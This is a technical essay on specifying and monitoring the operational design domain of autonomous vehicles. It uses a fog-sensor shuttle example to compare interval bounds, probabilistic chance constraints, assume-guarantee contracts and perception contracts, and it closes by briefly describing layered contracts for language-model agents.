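The drawback is an undecided range twice as wide as the error bound. A bound of 15 m leaves 30 m of readings undecided, and a bound of 30 m leaves 60 m. On a foggy evening with readings around 120 m, the 15 m bound would give "inside" all evening, while the 30 m bound would give "undecided". A shuttle that treats every undecided reading as a violation in effect uses a guard band as wide as its error bound.

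If the bound is wrong, the range is not guaranteed to contain the true value. Suppose the true visibility is 96 m and the sensor, with an actual error of 20 m, reads 116 m. Using a bound of 15 m, the monitor calculates a range of 101 to 131 m and reports "inside". The mistake cannot be detected from this reading alone, but a second sensor can sometimes expose it. If that sensor reads 84 m, also with a bound of 15 m, its range of 69 to 99 m does not overlap the first, so at least one of the bounds must be false. But if the second sensor reads exactly 96 m, its range is 81 to 111 m. The monitor then combines the two ranges into one of 101 to 111 m, which is narrower than either and excludes the true value.

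In the published review of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, a journal referee asked how anyone knows the figures for offset and noise, and whether the method is still sound if they are guesses. The paper takes the figures from the sensor's data sheet, which it treats as a contract between the manufacturer and the designer of the monitor, and states that all its conclusions depend on the sensor performing as specified. This answers the referee's question about logic, because the reasoning from the figures is valid whether or not they are true, but passengers' safety also depends on the figures being true.

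Another referee asked whether any real sensor's error consists exactly of a fixed offset and noise. This split is an additional assumption, and it can be false even when the total bound is true. Suppose the shuttle's sensor reads 10 m too high at first and 1 m too low a minute later, perhaps because it has warmed up. Both errors are well within the 15 m bound. The true visibilities are then 122 m and 106 m, a fall of 16 m, but the monitor reports that the fall is certainly at least 21 m. This is a false alarm, and drift in the other direction could hide a real fall. Designers can allow for drift by adding a generator for it, which makes the set wider again.

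### Are worst-case bounds too cautious to use?

Critics argue that worst-case bounds make a system unusable because the monitor must always allow for extreme errors occurring together, which rarely happens. The more attributes a specification has, the more likely at least one is undecided at any moment. Rego, Raffo and colleagues (2019) develop such methods themselves, and in *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* they accept that intervals, and even ordinary zonotopes, can be very conservative in some calculations.

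The usual reply is that much of this caution comes from discarding information, as it did with the two visibility readings. *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021) compared its guaranteed sets with the output of a Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state from noisy readings using statistics of the noise. The sets were about as large as the filter's three-sigma range, which covers about 99.7% of cases if the errors follow a normal distribution. Computing the sets required only a bound on the noise, not its statistics. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations that the numbers ξᵢ must satisfy, gave smaller sets but took longer to compute.

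More elaborate shapes do not always give tighter results. Holzinger and Althoff ran 14 methods on the same simulated problems with the same error bounds. For six connected water tanks, with some of the levels unmeasured, an interval method gave the smallest enclosing boxes. Those of the best ordinary zonotope method were about twice as wide on average. When the researchers measured width in random directions instead, a constrained zonotope method was the tightest. The interval method benefited from redundant quantities that the researchers had added to describe known relations between the tanks. It was also slower than the ordinary zonotope methods, taking 57 milliseconds per step against 2 to 12. With 30 tanks, only three of the methods produced estimates for all 100 steps. In several of the others, the sets grew until they included impossible water levels and the calculation broke down.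 The guarantee was never false, but a monitor can only return "undecided" once its set has grown without limit.

Each reading brings new noise and so adds a generator, and if a monitor runs for hours, the list would eventually fill the memory. The monitor has to replace many generators with a few that cover at least the same region, and the replacement method affects how often it raises false alarms. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues chose the method anew at each step on a simulated robot arm, which reduced false alarms from about 30% to 2%, with no misses in either case. They expect this to reduce unnecessary emergency stops.

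The reply fails when the true value is close to the limit. In 2026, Finkbeiner and colleagues added different amounts of noise to a recorded drive of 5,500 events and monitored it for compliance with the rules of an emissions test. In some settings, the monitor could not confirm that the trip was valid. An older tool with looser approximations had failed in the same settings, so more exact bounds did not help there. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to branches in the specification where the monitor could not determine which rule applied. They also found that the trip had come close to breaking the requirements even without the noise.

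The critics are therefore right about only some undecided verdicts. When a condition concerns a change or a combination, a better description of the errors can turn "undecided" into a definite answer without new hardware. The shuttle's single reading of 110 m can only be resolved by reducing the error itself. Removing all of the noise would still leave the 12 m offset and an undecided range of 98 to 122 m. If the operator instead checked the sensor against an accurate instrument and reduced the possible offset to 2 m, the total bound would fall to 5 m. The same reading would then mean 105 to 115 m, and the shuttle could continue.

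## What do probabilities add, and what do they assume?

An interval of 95 to 125 m does not show whether the shuttle's true visibility is more likely to be 110 m or 96 m. Most sensors make small errors more often than large ones, and a probabilistic condition makes use of this. It requires that, given the readings, the probability of being inside the operational design domain (ODD) is at least 1 minus a stated risk ε:

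P(x ∈ ODD | readings) ≥ 1 − ε

The shuttle may continue only if the probability that visibility is below 100 m is at most ε, which is set here to 0.05, or 5%. Engineers call this a chance constraint. Sensor data cannot determine ε, because ε depends on how much harm people will accept.

### From a reading to a risk

Suppose that the errors of the shuttle's sensor follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7.5 m. About 95% of them are then smaller than 15 m, the error bound used so far, and a few are larger. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international organization for legal metrology, gives the formula for a lower limit L, a best estimate y and a standard deviation u:

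P(x ≥ L) = Φ((y − L) / u)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The reading of 110 m is 10/7.5 = 1.33 standard deviations above the 100 m limit, and Φ(1.33) is 0.909. The chance that visibility is below the limit is therefore about 9.1%, which is too high for a 5% condition.

The formula also gives the lowest acceptable reading for a given risk. The reading must be at least 1.64 standard deviations above the limit (112.3 m) for a 5% risk, and 2.33 standard deviations above it (117.5 m) for a 1% risk. When errors are normal, a chance constraint on one attribute is therefore a guard band whose width depends on the accepted risk.

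The figure of 9.1% assumes that every visibility was equally likely before the sensor took its reading. Statisticians call the distribution that describes earlier knowledge a prior, and this one is a flat prior. The operator may know more than that. Suppose that records from similar evenings suggest a normal prior with a mean of 130 m and a standard deviation of 20 m. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities with new evidence, then gives an average of the prior mean y₀ and the reading m, weighted by their precision:

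y = (w₀y₀ + wₘm) / (w₀ + wₘ)

u = 1 / √(w₀ + wₘ)

The weights are w₀ = 1/20² and wₘ = 1/7.5², so the reading counts about seven times as much as the records. The estimate rises to 112.5 m, its standard deviation falls to 7.0 m, and the risk becomes 3.8%. The shuttle may now continue, although neither the sensor nor the reading has changed.

### What averaging cannot remove

The shuttle could also take more readings. Suppose that its error consists of a shared offset with a standard deviation of 6 m and independent noise of 4.5 m, which together give the same total of √(6² + 4.5²) = 7.5 m. Averaging n readings reduces only the noise:

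u = √(6² + 4.5²/n)

With a flat prior and readings that average 110 m, the results are:

| Number of readings | Standard deviation | Risk that visibility is below 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 m | 9.1% |
| 4 | 6.4 m | 5.9% |
| unlimited | 6.0 m | 4.8% |

A program that treated the whole 7.5 m as independent noise would calculate a risk of 0.4% after four readings, about a fifteenth of the correct figure, and its calculated uncertainty would shrink with every further reading. OIML's formulas assume that users have already corrected every significant systematic error they recognize, and the calculation omits any bias they have not recognized.

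### Risk per moment, per trip and over a fleet

A risk of 1% is ambiguous until the specification states what it applies to. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) distinguishes *individual* chance constraints, which limit the risk of breaking each condition separately, from *joint* constraints, which limit the risk of breaking at least one of them. For the shuttle, each condition could be the visibility requirement at one second of a trip.

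Suppose a trip lasts ten minutes and the risk of a violation is exactly 1% in each of its 600 seconds. If violations in different seconds were independent, the chance of at least one during the trip would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If the fog and the sensor's error stayed the same throughout, the violations would all fall on the same trips and the risk per trip would be 1%. The real risk per trip lies between these figures, and a limit on the risk per second does not determine it.

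Whatever this dependence is, Boole's inequality guarantees that the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the separate chances. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the permitted total equally between the time steps. For a 1% risk per trip, the shuttle would get 0.0017% per second and need readings of at least 131 m instead of 117.5 m. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) instead allocates more of the total where this most improves the plan's objective value.

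The guarantee can be very cautious because Boole's inequality ignores correlation, as *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out. The shuttle's shared error is such a correlation. The method is still used, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

A small risk per trip leads to regular violations across a large fleet. If 1,000 shuttles each make ten trips a day, and each trip has a 1% risk of a violation, the operator should expect about 100 trips with a violation each day. Dependence between trips does not change this average, but one foggy evening could cause many of the violations at once.

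The average risk across a fleet can also be much lower than the risk at the limit. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) distinguishes the risk given one particular reading from the global risk over all items. Suppose that visibility follows the prior with a mean of 130 m, and that the shuttle drives whenever it measures 115 m or more. At a reading of exactly 115 m, the risk that visibility is below 100 m is 0.8%. Overall, the shuttle drives in visibility below 100 m only about 0.03% of the time, because most readings are far from the limit.

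Temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time, makes it possible to write these differences down. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, introduced a version in which each basic condition must hold with a probability above 1 − ε. Their "always" operator applies that test separately at every moment. These two requirements therefore differ:

- always [P(visibility ≥ 100 m) > 0.95]
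- P(always [visibility ≥ 100 m]) > 0.95

Their logic expresses the upper one, which limits the risk per moment. A passenger would probably care more about the lower one, which limits the risk per trip.

Sadigh and Kapoor tested the logic on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to fly below a ceiling at an unknown position. The drone always had to stay where its classifier gave a probability of safety above 0.95. The classifier's early estimate put the ceiling too high, and the drone would have hit the ceiling if the controller had not kept updating the estimate. A system can therefore meet a probabilistic condition according to its own estimates while it is in danger.

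### Forecasting the conditions

Handing over or stopping takes time, so the risk a few seconds ahead matters as well as the risk now. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, forecast the attributes of the operational design domain over a short horizon, such as ten steps of half a second. Their simplest model has two equations:

Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ

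Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

G is the observed attribute and F is the hidden state behind it, which the system estimates from past readings. V is sensor noise, and W is the random change in F between steps. The system calculates the probability that G will be outside the domain k steps ahead. It issues a standard warning if this probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one.

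For the shuttle, suppose that visibility typically changes by 3 m in each half-second step. Starting from the single reading of 110 m, the standard deviation of the true visibility after ten steps is √(7.5² + 10 × 3²), or 12.1 m. The chance that visibility will then be below 100 m is about 20%, compared with 9.1% now. With thresholds of 10% and 30%, the shuttle would issue a standard warning because the forecast risk exceeds 10%, even though the present risk does not.

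The published test behind such a warning concerns G, the future observation, rather than F, the hidden state. The chance that the *sensor* will read below 100 m is about 24%, which includes the noise in the new reading. The test also considers only the end of the horizon, and the chance of dropping below the limit at some point during those five seconds may be higher. This simple model treats sensor error as new noise at each step, so a developer would have to add a term for a lasting bias.

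After a critical warning, the system compares the expected value of automated and manual driving, counting safety, comfort and travel time. If manual driving scores higher, it prompts the human to take over. Otherwise it makes an emergency stop, because it is about to leave its domain.

Ríos Insua and colleagues tested a simplified version on 1,000 simulated roads with rocks and puddles. Every crash happened while a distracted human was driving. Crashes and skids fell substantially when the researchers raised the probability of an obstacle needed to trigger an alarm and had the system take back control at a 50% probability of distraction instead of 75%. The forecasting method was the same in both cases, so a good forecast is not enough if the thresholds, which the model takes as given, are badly chosen.

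### How far can the percentages be trusted?

The first weakness is that the probabilities depend on an assumed distribution of errors. If developers know only that the error is at most 15 m, JCGM (2008), the committee behind the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, advises them to assume that all values within the bound are equally likely. Under this assumption, the interval of 95 to 125 m gives about a 17% chance that visibility is below 100 m. JCGM also says it is often more realistic to assume that values near the bounds are less likely. A triangular distribution over the same interval gives 5.6%, a threefold difference that comes entirely from the assumption.

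Small risks depend on the tails of the distribution, where large errors are rare and tests provide few examples. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (2023) avoids assuming a normal distribution by using the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which holds for any distribution with a single peak. At z standard deviations from the mean, for z above about 1.29, the tail contains at most:

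4 / (9(1 + z²))

For the shuttle's reading of 110 m, the inequality gives a risk of at most 16%, compared with 9.1% for a normal distribution. To guarantee a risk of at most 1%, the shuttle would need a reading of about 149 m. That is 32 m more than the 117.5 m needed under a normal distribution, because the shape of the tail is unknown. The inequality still requires the correct mean and standard deviation.

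The stated probabilities may also be poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated monitor reports a 9% risk, violations occur about 9% of the time. JCGM notes that a standard deviation estimated from ten observations is uncertain by 24%. If the shuttle's standard deviation of 7.5 m came from ten tests, the true value could easily be 5.7 or 9.3 m, and the risk at 110 m could be 4% or 14%. At 117.5 m, the calculated risk is 1%, but it could be 0.1% or 3%. Small probabilities, which safety cases often depend on, are therefore the least reliable.

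More tests help only if they represent the conditions in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with nine cats for every dog, 86% with the proportions reversed, and 90.7% with the actual ratio in Germany. Wiesbrock therefore proposes assigning probabilities to the conditions in an operational design domain and drawing test cases in proportion to them. Similarly, a fog sensor that is well calibrated over a year could be badly calibrated in sleet.

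The prior causes the most disagreement. OIML suggests deriving one from measurements of similar items, but this assumes a stable process, and records from ordinary autumn evenings may not describe tonight's fog. If a prior mean of 90 m suits tonight better than 130 m, the risk at a reading of 110 m is 14% rather than 3.8%. A flat prior doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats a visibility of 50 m and one of 50 km as equally plausible.

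In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) analyse a case in which worse data lowers the calculated risk. Operators estimate how closely two satellites will pass and calculate the probability of a collision. If the estimated distance is five times the satellites' combined radius, the probability given by the standard formula peaks at about 1.5%, when the standard deviation of the estimate is about 3.5 times that radius. It falls to 0.4% when the standard deviation is ten times the radius and to 0.005% at 100 times, well below the 0.044% at which a NASA group treats an encounter as high risk. Poor tracking spreads the probability over a larger region and leaves less for the small part where the satellites would collide, but it does not change how closely they will pass.

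Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Whenever ordinary probabilities represent a lack of knowledge about a fixed fact, some false statements are likely to receive high credibility. They recommend that operators instead draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite and manoeuvre if the regions overlap. This is close to the interval approach.

A similar effect can occur with the shuttle. With the prior mean of 130 m, a reading of 95 m implies a 54% risk. If the sensor's standard deviation were 15 m instead of 7.5 m, the same reading would imply only 26%, because the calculation would rely more on the records. This reasoning is correct if the records describe tonight's fog, and the percentage is then a frequency over similar evenings. The objection is much stronger against priors that nobody derived from data, and against treating a fixed sensor bias as if it varied from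 reading to reading.

### Ranges of probabilities

Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead of a single one and reports the lowest and highest results. If the shuttle's developers can say only that the prior mean is between 90 and 130 m, the risk at a reading of 110 m is between 3.8% and 14%. The shuttle meets a 15% condition for any prior mean in that range, but whether it meets a 5% condition depends on which prior mean is right.

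Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, applied this idea to an underwater robot that inspects and repairs offshore wind turbines. For events that recur, they estimate a rate λ from n events in t hours:

λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the rate that experts expected, and t₀ is the weight given to their opinion, measured in hours of observation. Zhao and colleagues allow a range for each. Suppose experts expect ice to cover the shuttle's fog sensor between one and five times per 1,000 hours, and their opinion is given the weight of 500 to 2,000 hours of observation. If the fleet then records four cases in 2,000 hours, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 3.5 per 1,000 hours. If it records 30 cases, the range becomes 8 to 13, which is wider than the experts' original range. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots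 Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes this widening as useful because it reveals a conflict between the prior and the data.

For catastrophic failures that have never happened, there is little data to correct a bad prior. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask only how likely the failure rate is to fall within each of a few bands, and calculate the range of estimates over every prior consistent with those probabilities. They then use these ranges in a model of the whole mission, which gives a range for the probability of success.

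Imprecise probability methods make the doubt visible, but developers still have to choose the set of priors. A set that is too narrow can exclude the truth, just as an error bound that is too tight can. If developers admit every possible prior, the resulting range of probabilities stays at 0 to 100% whatever the readings are. These methods are most convincing when developers can defend the ends of the range of priors with evidence, such as the foggiest and clearest months on record.

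### The same reading under each specification

The table compares verdicts on a reading of 110 m at an accepted risk of 5%. "Undecided" means the monitor cannot establish either "inside" or "outside" with the required confidence.

| Specification | Main assumption | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | No error exceeds 15 m | 95 to 125 m | undecided |
| Probability, flat prior | Normal errors, 7.5 m | 9.1% risk | undecided |
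| Probability, prior from records | Also a prior mean of 130 m | 3.8% risk | inside |
| Range of probabilities | Also a prior mean of 90 to 130 m | 3.8% to 14% risk | undecided |

Only the specification with the most assumptions allows the shuttle to continue. Whether that is an advantage depends on how good the records are.

Probabilities add detail within the undecided range. The interval monitor gives the same verdict at 101 m and 114 m, but with a flat prior the risk is 45% at the lower reading and 3% at the higher one. A shuttle could reasonably stop in the first case and slow down in the second. OIML similarly says that if an interval containing the true value with 95% probability crosses the limit, nobody can decide whether the item conforms without knowing the distribution.

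At a reading of 115 m, the interval monitor reports "inside" and rules out a violation. But if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7.5 m, about 4.6% of them exceed the 15 m bound, and half of those overstate visibility. With a flat prior, this reading then carries a 2.3% risk that visibility is below 100 m.

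## How do contracts divide responsibility for uncertain conditions?

The team that programs an interval monitor usually takes its error bound from a contract with the company that makes the sensor. Formally, a contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about the component's behaviour:

C = (A, G)

For the shuttle's sensor, A might be that the lens is clean, and G that every reading is within 15 m of the true visibility. If M is the set of all behaviours that the component can show, the component satisfies the contract when:

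M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, whenever the assumption holds, so does the guarantee.

Contracts come from software engineering, where programmers state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to physical systems whose parts come from different suppliers, and treats contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between those companies. According to the paper, incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as missing failure rates, repeatedly cause rework between companies.

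Two basic checks catch badly written contracts. A contract is consistent if some component could satisfy it. One that promises a first reading within one second of switching on, with that reading averaged over a full minute, is inconsistent. A contract is compatible if some environment could meet its assumption. One that assumes visibility is both above 100 m and below 50 m is incompatible, which can happen when two teams each add a clause.

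### Replacing and combining components

One component can safely replace another if its contract refines the old one, which means that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if:

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∩ A ⊆ G

Suppose the shuttle's sensor is accurate to 15 m at any temperature, and the operator finds one that is accurate to 5 m but works only above freezing. Despite the better accuracy, the new sensor's contract does not refine the old sensor's contract, because its assumption about temperature is stricter. If the operator fitted the new sensor anyway, the shuttle would drive on frosty mornings with no guaranteed limit on the sensor's error.

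Composition gives the contract of several components working together. The combined guarantee is that every component keeps its own contract. For two components, the combined assumption is the weakest condition A for which:

A ∧ G₁ ⇒ A₂

A ∧ G₂ ⇒ A₁

Here each G stands for the whole promise, "if the component's assumption holds, so does its guarantee". One component can therefore guarantee what another assumes, and only the assumptions that no component covers remain as assumptions about the outside world. The shuttle's monitor assumes readings within 15 m, and the sensor guarantees them, so the combined contract drops this assumption. It still assumes that the sensor's lens is clean, and somebody, probably the operator, has to clean it. Benveniste and colleagues emphasize that suppliers can then work independently, because if each part satisfies its own contract, the parts together satisfy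 the combined one.

A component may have several contracts, such as one for accuracy and one for timing. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had already represented components this way. The later theory also defines how to merge the contracts, and how to calculate what an additional part must do for an existing design to meet a new contract.

### When an assumption fails

A contract's guarantee G applies only while its assumption A holds, because the condition M ∩ A ⊆ G covers only behaviours inside A. If the contract assumes a clean lens, a sensor with mud on its lens could read 500 m in thick fog and still satisfy the contract. This protects the supplier from blame for conditions it excluded, but passengers are still exposed to them.

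The vehicle therefore has to monitor the assumptions too. Engineers can generate observers, programs that check whether a contract holds, directly from formally written contracts. Benveniste and colleagues suggest building them into the running system to diagnose failures. On the shuttle, one observer might check the lens for dirt every second. That observer would have assumptions of its own, so at some point the developers have to accept a condition that nothing on board checks and say who is responsible for it.

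### Three contracts for the shuttle

Three components have to work when fog closes in on the shuttle. The sensor must keep its error bound, the monitor must report in time, and the fallback must bring the shuttle to a mitigated risk condition. Their contracts might look like this:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | weather inside the operational design domain, clean lens | readings within 15 m of the true visibility | at least 0.999 |
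| Monitor | readings within 15 m of the true visibility | a report within 1 second of visibility falling below 100 m | at least 0.998 |
| Fallback | a report within 1 second, no ice on the road | a mitigated risk condition within 10 seconds of the report | at least 0.999 |

A stochastic, or probabilistic, contract is one whose guarantee holds with a stated probability. The probabilities here apply to each occasion when visibility falls below the limit, provided the outside assumptions hold.

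The chain fails only if at least one guarantee fails. Boole's inequality, which limited the risk per trip, also limits the probability of this:

P(chain fails) ≤ 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.004

P(chain succeeds) ≥ 1 − 0.004 = 0.996

This calculation covers the worst case, in which no two failures ever occur on the same occasion, so it does not assume that the failures are independent. If they were independent, the probability of success would be 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.999, or 0.996005, which is only five more successes per million occasions.

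The figures might instead be conditional. Testers would probably give the monitor accurate readings, find that it reports in time on 99.8% of occasions, and then test the fallback with timely reports. The chain rule of probability lets us multiply these figures, again without assuming independence, to get 0.996005. Either way, the chain succeeds with probability at least 0.996, so an operator should expect no more than about four failures in 1,000 occasions.

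The outside assumptions can matter more than the components. If the lens is dirty or the road is icy on 1% of occasions, the guaranteed probability of success falls from 0.996 to 0.99 × 0.996, or about 0.986. The allowance for failure more than triples, from 0.4% to about 1.4%, with the same components.

### An assumption that depends on the answer

The table uses the figure of 0.996 where it does not apply. The sensor's error bound holds on the assumption that the weather is inside the operational design domain, which requires visibility of at least 100 m. But the monitor needs accurate readings when visibility is below 100 m, so the assumption is false in every case the calculation covers.

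The customer specifies the weather in which the shuttle will operate, and the sensor maker tests its product in that weather.

In fog with 50 m of visibility, the sensor might read 130 m. The monitor would then calculate a range of 115 to 145 m and report "inside", and the shuttle would drive on through fog that its developers excluded. All three suppliers would still have kept their contracts, because the sensor maker's contract assumes there is no such fog, the monitor's contract assumes readings within 15 m of the true visibility, and the fallback never receives an "outside" report. Responsibility lies with whoever combined the contracts without noticing that the sensor maker's assumption would fail.

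Under the contract, if the lens is clean, a reading below 85 m still proves that the shuttle is outside its domain, because the sensor would read at least 85 m in any permitted visibility. No reading, however high, can prove that the shuttle is inside its domain, because the sensor may read anything when visibility is below 100 m. A reading of 130 m, for example, fits a visibility of 115 to 145 m, but it also fits any visibility below 100 m.

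Contracts between components can also be circular. If each of two components is guaranteed to work only when the other does, both can fail without either breaking its contract. Both will keep working, however, if they start correctly and each is guaranteed to work for the next second whenever the other has worked so far.

### Breaking the circle

Developers can widen the sensor's assumption by testing the sensor in fog thicker than the shuttle's 100 m limit allows. The tests might support an error bound of 30 m for visibility between 50 and 100 m, and 15 m above that. The sensor would then always read less than 130 m when visibility is between 50 m and the limit, so a reading of 130 m or more would establish "inside". Raising the threshold from 115 m to 130 m would cause more unnecessary stops.

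There is still no error bound below 50 m, so the argument relies on the monitor reporting a violation before visibility drops that far. The shuttle starts in clear air. If fog always thickens gradually enough for the sensor to take at least one reading between 50 and 100 m, the monitor reports a violation before the sensor leaves its tested range. The monitor must then keep the alarm on even if later readings improve, because they may come from fog in which the bound no longer holds. At 50 km/h the shuttle travels 14 m between readings a second apart, so in a very abrupt fog bank, visibility could still fall from above 100 m to below 50 m between readings.

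An independent sensor avoids this circularity if its accuracy does not depend on the same fog. For example, a roadside instrument built for dense fog could radio its readings to the shuttle. Aviation has a standard pattern for such checks, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines its use with machine learning. In this pattern, a simple, separate monitor watches a complex function and can disconnect its output or mark it invalid. Designers typically hold the monitor to level A, the most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels, and the complex function only to level C.

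Whether failures are independent matters far more for a backup than for a chain. If two sensors each fail independently on one occasion in a thousand, both fail together on one in a million. If the same fog causes both failures, they could fail together on one occasion in a thousand. A second copy of the same lidar would therefore add little protection.

The remaining option is to make the failure detectable. The sensor then guarantees that, in any weather, its reading is either within 15 m or marked invalid, and the monitor treats an invalid reading as a violation. Fenn and colleagues describe a similar duty in aircraft with a backup function, where the main function must detect its own errors, suspend itself and alert the backup. They warn that self-diagnosis can be harder with machine learning than with traditional software, and that there is little evidence that perception systems using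 machine learning can do it. A sensor can easily detect a complete loss of signal, but a steady, plausible reading of 130 m in dense fog shows little sign of error.

Testing beyond the limit is probably the best place to start, because the other remedies depend on it. Developers cannot know whether a second sensor works in dense fog, or whether the first one flags its bad readings there, until they have tested both in those conditions.

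### Perception contracts

Cameras make an error bound harder to state. A fog sensor may come with a data sheet, but a neural network that finds lane markings or a runway in an image has no such specification, and its errors vary with light, weather and position. Researchers led by Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois have developed perception contracts to fill this gap. A perception contract is a function M that gives, for each true state x of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, the set of estimates that the vision system may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

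- conformance: in the chosen environments, the vision system's estimate always lies in M(x)
- correctness: the vehicle stays safe if its controller receives any estimates from M(x)

A larger set makes conformance easier but correctness harder, because the controller has to tolerate larger errors. If no set meets both conditions in every environment, developers can remove environments until some set does. The remaining environments are in effect an operational design domain for the vision system.

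*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated car that keeps its lane and a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of corn. At each position, Hsieh and colleagues estimated the perception network's typical output by regression, then calculated the largest set of outputs around it for which the controller would keep the vehicle safe. The vehicle is therefore safe as long as the real network's output stays within that set. It did so more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space, which they attribute to their strict safety requirement. They propose using such results as a scientific basis for defining operational design domains.

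### Landing an aircraft by camera

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later searched for the safe conditions automatically. The study simulated an aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away, using the real code of a prototype vision system, and varied the ambient brightness and the sun's angle. To be safe, the aircraft had to stay inside a corridor that narrowed towards the touchdown point.

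The algorithm samples the vision system's estimates in all of the lighting conditions and fits a contract to them. It then calculates every position that the aircraft could reach if its estimates obeyed the contract. When some of these positions lie outside the corridor, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and fits a new contract. Li and colleagues required at least 90% of estimates to conform. They chose the number of samples n from the formula:

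n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

ε is how far the true conformance rate may fall below the measured one, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger shortfall. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, the formula gives about 34,500 samples, and 40,000 were used.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions with a measured conformance of 92.4%. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 random simulated landings under these conditions, but left it in eight of 10 landings under the rejected conditions. In a second case study, a simulated drone had to fly through gates in fog and dim light. None of its 20 flights inside the conditions the algorithm found had violations, compared with 19 of 20 flights outside them.

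Whether the lighting was safe depended on brightness and sun angle together. On a brightness scale where 1.0 was normal, the vision system did badly in much of the region below 0.6. But it worked at 0.4 to 0.6 when the sun was at an angle of about 14 to 23 degrees, because the sun lit up the runway. At the same sun angles and almost normal brightness, glare hid the runway's features and the system failed. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle would therefore exclude some safe combinations or include some dangerous ones.

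The evidence for safety is weaker than readers may infer from the word "contract". The mathematical proof requires every estimate to conform, but 7.6% of the sampled estimates did not. During the 30 landings, only 1.4% of estimates failed to conform. One flight left the calculated reachable region, although it stayed in the corridor. Occasional large errors apparently did little harm, but 30 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

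The method also has a circular step, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. They need to know roughly where the aircraft can go before they can build the contract, and they then use the contract to prove where it can go. They start with a very generous estimate of the reachable positions and prove that the aircraft stays in a much smaller region. This is the same remedy as testing the fog sensor well beyond the shuttle's limit.

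### From design to operation

The landing figures apply only if lighting in service resembles the lighting in the samples. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address this with a two-part guarantee. They first use data from one environment to build a model with ranges of probabilities, and calculate a minimum probability of safe behaviour. They then use data from a new environment to calculate the confidence that the model covers it. The result might be "with 90% confidence, at least 95% of trips will be safe", and the confidence falls as the new environment differs more from the first.

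In a synthetic navigation task and a simulation of a car climbing a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It needs recordings from the new environment that include the vehicle's true state, so it could help developers decide whether to approve a shuttle for a second city, but not whether the shuttle should keep driving when it runs into fog.

During operation, the true state is exactly what the vehicle lacks, so a controller cannot look up M(x). It can instead invert the contract and find every state that could have produced the estimate y:

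M⁻¹(y) = {x | y ∈ M(x)}

If a fog sensor has an error bound of 15 m, the inverse contract for a reading of 110 m places the true value between 95 and 125 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reported that a simple controller could achieve safe control using inverse contracts learned from data.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the idea to simulated cars that follow another vehicle in different weather. Their program learns the inverse from data, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in the set, such as the shortest possible distance to the car ahead. In 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated its safety requirement, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%), and those drives took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to imperfect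 conformance. If the learned set leaves out the true state, acting on its riskiest member may not be cautious enough.

### Contracts for language-model agents

In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues extend probabilistic contracts to language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools or machines. They argue that no single safety check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their architecture has three layers, and each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. The user layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and rules before the agent observes the world. The operational layer then checks whether present conditions are inside the operational design domain.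 The functional layer controls movements and forces while the agent acts.

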